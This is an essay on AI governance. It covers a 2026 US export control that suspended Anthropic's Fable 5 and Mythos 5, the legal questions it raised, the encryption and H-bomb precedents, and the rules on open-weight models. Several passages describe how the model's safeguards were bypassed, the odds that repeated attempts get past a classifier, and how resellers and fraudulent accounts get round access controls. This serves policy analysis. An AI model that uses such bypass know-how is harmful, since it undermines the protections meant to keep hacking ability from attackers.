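Covert tests would be more informative. An outside body could open accounts with several providers and have testers pursue harmless projects that resemble dangerous ones in structure, without warning the monitoring staff. It would record how many projects the providers caught, how much each tester had obtained by then, and how soon a banned tester got back in. It would also need to count the legitimate scientists the same system flagged, because a provider could catch every tester by blocking all biology requests.

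A provider would have to catch 29 out of 29 such projects, or 45 out of 46, to show with 95% confidence that its monitoring catches more than 90% of them. Ninety percent is the lowest detection rate that the IAEA's advisers recommended for diversions. Running some projects through one company and others through several, with and without shared information, would show how much sharing helps. An authorised team could similarly test protections against weight theft by trying to remove a dummy file as large as the real one.

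Grey-market prices are another measure of whether the controls work, and tracking them needs no cooperation from the companies. If account checks and bans made access difficult, resellers would have to charge more for it. Uren reports that Chinese users can buy access to Claude for as much as 70 to 90% below the official price. Resellers can offer that discount partly because some of them exploit free credits, sell their customers' logs or secretly substitute a cheaper model, so it exaggerates how easy it is to get the genuine model. But a sustained rise in the genuine model's resale price would be good evidence that the controls had begun to work.

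## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

AI companies usually decide who may use their hosted models. In June 2026, however, the US government forbade Anthropic to let foreigners use its two newest models without a licence. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

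### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the programme for defenders that had begun with Mythos Preview.

On 2 June, shortly before the export controls, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could give officials up to 30 days to examine a new model before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out. Anthropic let officials preview its new model and worked with them on the risks.

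Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. R Street Institute's *The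 Fable Fiasco* recounts that Anthropic had switched off both models for all users worldwide by midnight. Older Claude models stayed available.

Anthropic shut everyone out because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig explains that businesses build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, so one company account may carry requests from staff of many nationalities. An internet address gives a rough location, but the letter was about citizenship and residency, and Anthropic can't distinguish a Canadian programmer visiting Ohio from an American at the next desk.

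Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the approved US organisations first, while it discussed access for its other Glasswing partners with the government.

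### How a letter can create an export control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, but it can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

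Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters were about specific customers, but this one covered every foreigner who might use the models.

The controls could reach people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Texas, this counts as an export to the engineer's home country, since the engineer could take the knowledge back there. The rule doesn't apply to citizens or permanent residents. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) warned that the rule risked locking out some of the Anthropic researchers who could fix the safeguards.

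Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

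The second ground fits poorly with an order that treated a Canadian lawyer the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. The order was also poorly suited to counterterrorism, because under the letter's terms an American planning an attack could have kept using Fable 5, while a British hospital's security team could not.

### Whether using a model is an export

A person abroad who sends Fable 5 a question gets back only text, so it isn't obvious what has been exported. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control, and the legal case differs for each.

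| Object of control | Why it might be an export | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They are the technology itself | Foreign staff who work with them | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | They may be information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | Users who ask for that kind of help | The letter named the models, without identifying any such answers or items |
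| Any use of the model | Using it might "release" its technology | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

The letter took the broadest approach, which is also the hardest to defend. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside the agency's rules, and that these opinions were still on its website when the letter went out.

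Congress also seems to have thought that the department lacked this power. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use.

The government's best reply is that selling Fable 5's answers may eventually hand over some of the technology, if customers can train their own model on those answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though someone with enough patience can reconstruct much of the source code from it. The essay concludes that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release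 just because someone could laboriously extract the technology.

That is a good argument about the wording of the rules, but distillation can still do harm. A nationality rule would do little to stop it, though, because the developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation already use fraudulent accounts.

Controlling dangerous answers would be more precise. It would legally require what model safeguards already try to do, which is to withhold certain kinds of help while letting people use the model. But officials would have to specify which answers they meant, and the company would have to recognise them reliably, so the dispute would return to how well the safeguards worked.

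In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for acting broadly. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and officials who fear that a model could give foreigners a cyber capability can stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Stopping the export first makes sense as an emergency measure, because nobody can take back an answer once a user has it. The argument is less convincing as a reason to keep a model offline for more than two weeks, by which time Anthropic and the government had examined the evidence together.

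Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to consider the case.

### Two accounts of the Amazon report

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the gravest public account of Amazon's finding. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused because it cared more about keeping its product on sale than about safety.

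Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix any flaws, and that the company had seen it find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It added that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence.

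After reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement didn't mention. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws as Fable 5.

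Officials and Anthropic disagreed more about what Fable 5 might do next than about what it had already done. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, officials took the report as a sign that someone would soon unlock the model's strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that Fable 5's filters had a wide "safety margin", meaning they blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Someone could therefore get past the filters and still get only routine work from the model.

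Anthropic distinguishes such minor bypasses from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. It said nobody had yet found a universal bypass for Fable 5, though it expected someone eventually would.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's account is more convincing. CyberScoop also found that the abilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge, and the department's letter gave no technical explanation. However, Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had a financial interest in getting a valuable product back on sale. Independent tests of how far the technique could be taken would have been better evidence than a list of other models that could match its first results.

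### The new classifier

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much routine defensive work.

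Blocking 99% of attempts is less protective against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would get through about 63% of the time. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic might notice the run of blocked requests. The company also says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

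When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so for the work in Amazon's report, the classifier mainly changed which Claude model answered. It may still be worthwhile if someone could have developed the technique into a way of reaching abilities that only Fable 5 had.

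Testers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that they judged both sets extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of the original safeguards, which another part had considered too weak to leave in use.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and its first version scores a bypass on four criteria:

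- how far it takes the user beyond what other tools, including weaker models, already offer
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, though perhaps high on the last, since asking a model to fix software is a well-known technique. A scale like this would have given both sides the same test in June, though it wouldn't have settled the facts.

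### What the shutdown reached

Anthropic cut off access worldwide in less than seven hours. No government could collect exported chips that quickly, and nobody can collect published weights at all. The company's servers turned out to be an effective chokepoint, which suggests the R Street Institute is wrong to argue that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist and officials can track an inventory by serial number. Users kept any answers they had collected in the three days after the launch.

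An exporter of reactor fuel can refuse a single buyer, but Anthropic had to refuse everybody because the servers couldn't distinguish one user from another. This hurt Americans whom the letter didn't mention and allied countries, whose cyber capabilities Axios described as "stunted" by the loss.

The second letter avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. Foreign employees of a listed organisation could also use Mythos 5. This is closer to how nuclear suppliers work, where a named recipient is responsible for what happens on the site. It suits a few dozen large companies better than thousands of hospitals and water utilities, which would each need someone in government to vouch for them.

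Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship, as HSF Kramer noticed, so it might be able to obey a similar order in future without shutting everyone out. A passport check would still miss a foreigner who used a stolen API key, and it would not show what an American user intended.

The controls also did not cover similar models. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of Congress asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to one developer, and whether other public models had it, including open-weight ones that remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Anthropic's tests suggest that other public models did have this ability for the flaws in Amazon's report, so an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday night could have continued with GPT-5.5 or Kimi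 K2.7.

This partly supports Horowitz and Kahn's argument that refusing to supply something achieves little when buyers can get it elsewhere. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had hacking abilities that no open-weight model could match until later in the year, and those were worth withholding from attackers. Fable 5's safeguards already blocked most of these abilities, however, and only selected defenders had access to Mythos 5. The shutdown therefore probably took more away from defenders than from attackers.

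Reddie sees the episode as part of a wider shift by governments from regulating chips, code or weights to regulating who may use a model and for what. This makes companies the gatekeepers, because only they can monitor users and judge their intent.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary limit

The government treated OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, differently. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release it only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model to around 20 organisations on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

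The administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use GPT-5.6 (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the staggered release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's arrangement. No law required it, but Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a company that refused.

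The White House cleared a general release after technical testing, and OpenAI set it for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The limit had lasted 13 days. Starting with a short list and widening it was much less disruptive than recalling a product that businesses had already built into their software, and it avoided the problem of checking nationality.

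Thirteen days is a very short adaptation buffer. It is long enough for intelligence agencies to test a model and warn a few software companies, but organisations typically need several weeks to finish repairing flaws that attackers are already using.

### Rules made since June

The June executive order called for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In August the White House said the framework was complete but wouldn't reveal what was in it, The Next Web reported. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect safety testing, since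 the UK's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

There is reason to keep the test secret, because publishing it could help developers train a model to score just below the threshold and might show attackers which abilities worry officials most. But the IAEA publishes its significant quantities, so every country knows what its inspectors are looking for. Without a published test, a small AI developer can't easily tell whether its next model will need 30 days of review.

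In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House plan. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the administration and the companies set the first deadlines under this nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Auditors could find that a company's safeguards are weak, but the accord gives them no legal power to stop a release.

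Christopher Padilla, who had overseen export controls under George W. Bush, complained on LinkedIn that the bureau that stopped Fable was also letting high-end chips go to China for a share of the proceeds. In November BIS tightened its chip controls with a binding rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. They also need one for shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, unless the buyer is American-owned and certain reports are filed.

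The November rule regulates remote use without classifying it as an export. It requires a licence to ship the chips, and the data centre must find out who owns the companies renting the chips. It also formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have added some model weights to the list of controlled items but had never been enforced.

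## Attempts to control published information: the H-bomb article, encryption and open model weights

The Commerce Department could cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June because every request to the model went through Anthropic's servers. There is no server to switch off once somebody has published a magazine article, a small program or a file of model weights. The US government has tried to stop publication of the first two, but has so far chosen not to try with model weights.

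### The H-bomb article

Most US government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. But Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. It is a crime to communicate such "restricted data" with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to communicate it.

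In 1979 the government used this power against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department staff. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger came from concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

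Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the weapon would still take a large industrial effort. But he thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, so he preferred to risk wrongly restricting a magazine's freedom for a time.

The injunction bound the magazine, but other people could repeat Morland's work. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen weapons, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, put much of the same material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day because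 there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article that autumn.

The injunction therefore delayed the article by about six months. It may also have made the information spread faster, because the lawsuit revealed that Morland was roughly right and gave hobbyists a reason to look for the same answer. No appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, so the question remains open.

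Secrecy works better for information that stays inside the laboratories, such as exact dimensions and manufacturing methods. The people who know these details hold security clearances and could lose their jobs or go to prison for revealing them. The government can supervise these people, but not everyone who can read published material in a library.

### Whether a model could be born secret

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue that the rule could apply to AI. If a model explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer might be restricted data even if the model had assembled it only from public sources, as Morland did. Just Security makes a similar argument about export rules, which define controlled technical information by what it is useful for, whether a person or a model produced it.

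Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers are secret. But if anyone can download a model's weights and retrieve the information, the weights themselves might be born secret, and publishing them might be a crime. The government wouldn't necessarily have to prove that the developer meant harm. Judge Warren treated the magazine's "reason to believe" as established once he considered the information dangerous, and AI companies' published warnings that their models might help people build nuclear weapons could count against the companies in court.

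Zhang and Henderson's reading of the law is plausible, but they are too confident in claiming a "high chance" of liability. The closest precedent is a preliminary injunction that never reached a final judgment and binds no other court. An AI company could also argue in its defence, as Morland could not, that it didn't know what was in the weights. Developers without security clearances can't easily check, because the government can't tell them exactly what to look for without revealing it. Anthropic got around this with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration, but Zhang and Henderson doubt that such private arrangements will work for smaller developers. They want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure for testing.

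The born-secret rule also has the wrong scope for counterterrorism, because it applies only to nuclear weapons and the United States has no equivalent for biology, where information matters more. An American court also could not stop a company in Beijing or Paris from publishing its model weights. Zhang and Henderson themselves end by asking whether governments should rely less on restricting information and more on measures further downstream.

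### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks, because it made foreign communications harder to spy on. According to MIT CSAIL's *Export controls*, in the 1990s it was illegal to export encryption software or technical information without permission, or to post it online where foreigners could get it.

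The rules limited the length of the key. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* puts the limit at 40 bits until 1996. The limit was meant to keep codes weak enough for US intelligence agencies to break by trying every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tried a billion keys a second would take about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, more than two years for 56-bit keys, and far longer than the age of the universe for 128-bit keys.

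Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that used much longer keys. According to *Export of cryptography from the United States*, someone uploaded it to the internet in 1991, and federal investigators opened a criminal case against Zimmermann for exporting munitions without a licence. They dropped it in 1996 without bringing charges. By then people around the world were using PGP. MIT Press had also printed the program's source code as a book, which was legal to export. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer edition to rebuild the program.

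Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules after the State Department told him he would need a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that courts could not adequately review their decisions. The full court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. People often cite the case for the principle that code is speech, but it left no binding appellate ruling.

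The government had been loosening its export controls for several years. In late 1996 it moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and it allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government dropped the key-length limits for most retail products, subject to a technical review, though some controls remain today.

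Officials wanted export controls on encryption to protect intelligence gathering and law enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* contrasts these aims with the objections of companies worried about foreign competitors. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that Congress had already recommended that officials consider whether buyers could get a controlled item abroad. Buyers increasingly could get encryption abroad, because the mathematics was in textbooks and one good programmer could turn it into a working product.

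### Slowing a technology without stopping it

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. Encryption supports this, because investigating Zimmermann couldn't remove any copies of PGP from foreign computers, whereas seizing a crate of centrifuge parts reduces the number available.

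By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* concludes from the same period that intangible code can be controlled. The two claims can both be true, because a government can have the legal power to restrict something and still be unable to stop it from spreading.

The encryption controls did slow the spread of cryptography. The law professor Michael Froomkin, in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, judged that they probably held it back even inside the United States, where anyone could legally use it. Software companies disliked maintaining a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else, and many customers used whatever came with the product. A control that some people evade can still work against those who don't look for a way around it. It can also deter large companies, which have staff and property within reach of the courts.

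This kind of success is only moderately useful against terrorists. The encryption controls mostly affected ordinary users, since anybody determined to have strong encryption could download PGP. But many criminals are careless or impatient, and an obstacle that stops half of them is worthwhile if it puts little burden on other people.

Export controls on encryption did substantial harm to other people, because encryption mainly protects its users. Some of that harm lasted long after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys designed for export, and that attackers could trick them into using those keys. Withholding an AI model's ability to design pathogens would do less harm, because that ability has less defensive value to ordinary users than encryption does. Hacking ability is closer to encryption, since defenders use the same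 skills to find and repair flaws.

Another difference is that only a few companies can train a leading AI model, whereas one person could write PGP. This makes AI easier to control than encryption was, because a government that wants to prevent publication can concentrate on those companies instead of watching every programmer. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the government loses this advantage for that model.

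### The American rule that left published weights alone

The US government considered restricting open weights before most current models existed. In July 2024, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and measure how long open models took to match closed ones. NTIA acknowledged that under this approach, evidence of a serious danger might appear only after someone had released the model.

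In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added some model weights to its control list. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to send certain closed weights to any country. BIS used training compute to decide which models to cover because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Later fine-tuning counted towards that total, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

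The controls exempted published weights. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those above the threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* points out. The second exemption makes sense if the aim is to avoid pointless paperwork, because a licence requirement can't stop a buyer from downloading a better model for free. But it also meant that one strong open release anywhere could have removed the controls on every weaker closed model.

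Under the first exemption, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them worldwide without one. This follows from the usual principle that US export rules don't cover published information. The principle suits scientific papers better than model weights, which can be run to do the work directly.

The rule was never tested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The chip rule of November 2026 formally cancelled it. Even if BIS had enforced the rule, it would not have restricted open weights, because it was meant to stop companies from transferring closed ones.

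### The American debate in 2026

By the summer of 2026, open-weight models were close enough to the best closed ones to revive the question of whether to restrict publication. An industry letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defended open models by comparing them with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and supports the US military. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that domestic rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them. These are good reasons to value open models in general, but they don't settle whether a developer should publish one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

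On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing new models before release. The voluntary review would exempt American open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing US media, reported that the review would apply to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models might face testing later if their capabilities jumped.

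This makes sense if the government wants to find new dangers early, since the best models are usually closed. It makes less sense if the target is a fixed capability, because the release that permanently puts a dangerous ability within terrorists' reach will probably be an open-weight model. Officials can ask a company to repair or withdraw a closed model after launch, as they did in June, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models.

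### China's draft controls

China has more reason to worry about open weights because its companies publish the strongest open models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Beijing could stop those releases at any time, so officials must have considered the risks acceptable so far. Open models have won Chinese companies users and investors abroad. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves.

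Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change Beijing's mind. He doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already monitors online communication closely. There were signs of concern by July, when China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the options discussed went as far as barring public release.

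On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Its tests for large models include training with 10²⁶ operations, having at least two trillion parameters (weights), or ranking in the global top ten on certain assessments (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). The proposal would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026) and tools that generate malicious code (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

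The tests would cover different models. Epoch AI estimates that several leading Chinese open-weight models fall far below the first threshold, so a rule based on compute alone would have missed them. The top-ten test could cover such models, but a model would drop out of the ranking as better ones appeared, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The ban on malicious-code tools comes closest to targeting a fixed capability, but it would be hard to apply to a general model because such a model learns to write malware partly by learning to write ordinary software.

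AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Companies have had to register certain overseas transfers since 16 October. On 22 October, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

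CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* presents the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models. Beijing still allows open-weight releases, but Chinese companies now have to go through a government procedure before a transfer, and Beijing could later use that procedure to refuse one. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

| Activity | United States, early December 2026 | China, early December 2026 |
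|---|---|---|
| Publishing new weights | No licence needed; voluntary testing exempts American open-weight models | Registration for certain transfers; draft adds simplified licensing for open-source exports |
| Weights already public | Outside export controls | Outside the draft controls |
| Sending closed weights abroad | No listed control on advanced weights since the 2025 rule ended, though BIS can order a company to get a licence | Registration for certain transfers; draft would restrict some models and ban others |
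| Foreigners' use of hosted models | Generally allowed; the June order blocked two models for 18 days | Outside the draft controls |

The United States has intervened over hosted models, which a developer can still monitor and switch off, but has left publication unrestricted. China proposes nearly the opposite, controlling transfers of the technology but leaving hosted access alone. China has chosen the better point to intervene if the aim is to keep capabilities from terrorists, although its officials also have commercial reasons. One consultant quoted by EconoTimes thinks Beijing mainly wants to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad.

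### Chokepoints before and after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. If so, the most valuable chokepoint is the decision whether to publish, because it is the last chance to keep the information from everyone.

After publication, a government could ask websites such as Hugging Face to take a model down. This would remove the easiest source, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep sharing them. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

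The computers that run the model are a better target for controls. Large models usually need rented hardware, and a cloud company can check its customers and refuse to host a version with its refusals removed. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* similarly argues that cloud computing has physical limits that open-source information lacks. This control weakens as running a model gets cheaper, because a capability that requires a rented cluster today may soon run without one. Gomes cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 between November 2022 and October 2024, a halving about every three months.

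Restricting publication raises the same free-speech problem as Bernstein's case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Other mathematicians could read and discuss Bernstein's source code, whereas nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Researchers do study weights, however, and need copies to do so.

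The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and bear the burden of proof. A licensing office for weights could meet these conditions if, for instance, it had 30 days to test a model and then had to show a judge evidence of a specific dangerous ability. A judge with a security clearance could examine that evidence in private. The June letter to Anthropic would not have met these conditions, because it took effect at once and gave no technical explanation.

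These protections would also make the controls more effective. An office that had to prove a particular danger would have to test for it, and would have less reason to object to harmless models. The office's main limitation would be geographical. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. A single country could enforce a ban against its own companies, but it would gain little unless their models were more capable than those published by companies elsewhere. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home.

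### Whether restriction can make people less safe

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative could be worse than ineffective, because it may move risk somewhere harder to see. People would turn to unofficial tools, smuggled chips and providers outside Western regulation. Countries that can't train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign companies. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with graphics processors available in 30 of them.

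There is good evidence that people look for substitutes. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, which Gomes cites, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. Z.ai's staff moved to less protected models when they couldn't get what they wanted from Fable. But a ban can reduce total use even if some people evade it. The Gartner survey doesn't show how many employees broke the rules, or how many would have used the tools if they had been allowed. The behavior of office workers who want a convenient writing aid is also a poor guide to how people planning an attack would behave.

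Displacement can make things worse if people were using a monitored service before. Suppose 100 would-be attackers use a hosted model and the provider catches 60 of them, so 40 get help. The government then shuts down the service, and 30 of the 100 give up while the other 70 switch to equally capable models that nobody monitors. Now 70 get help. Restriction reduces the number who get help only if the share who give up is larger than the share the provider would have caught.

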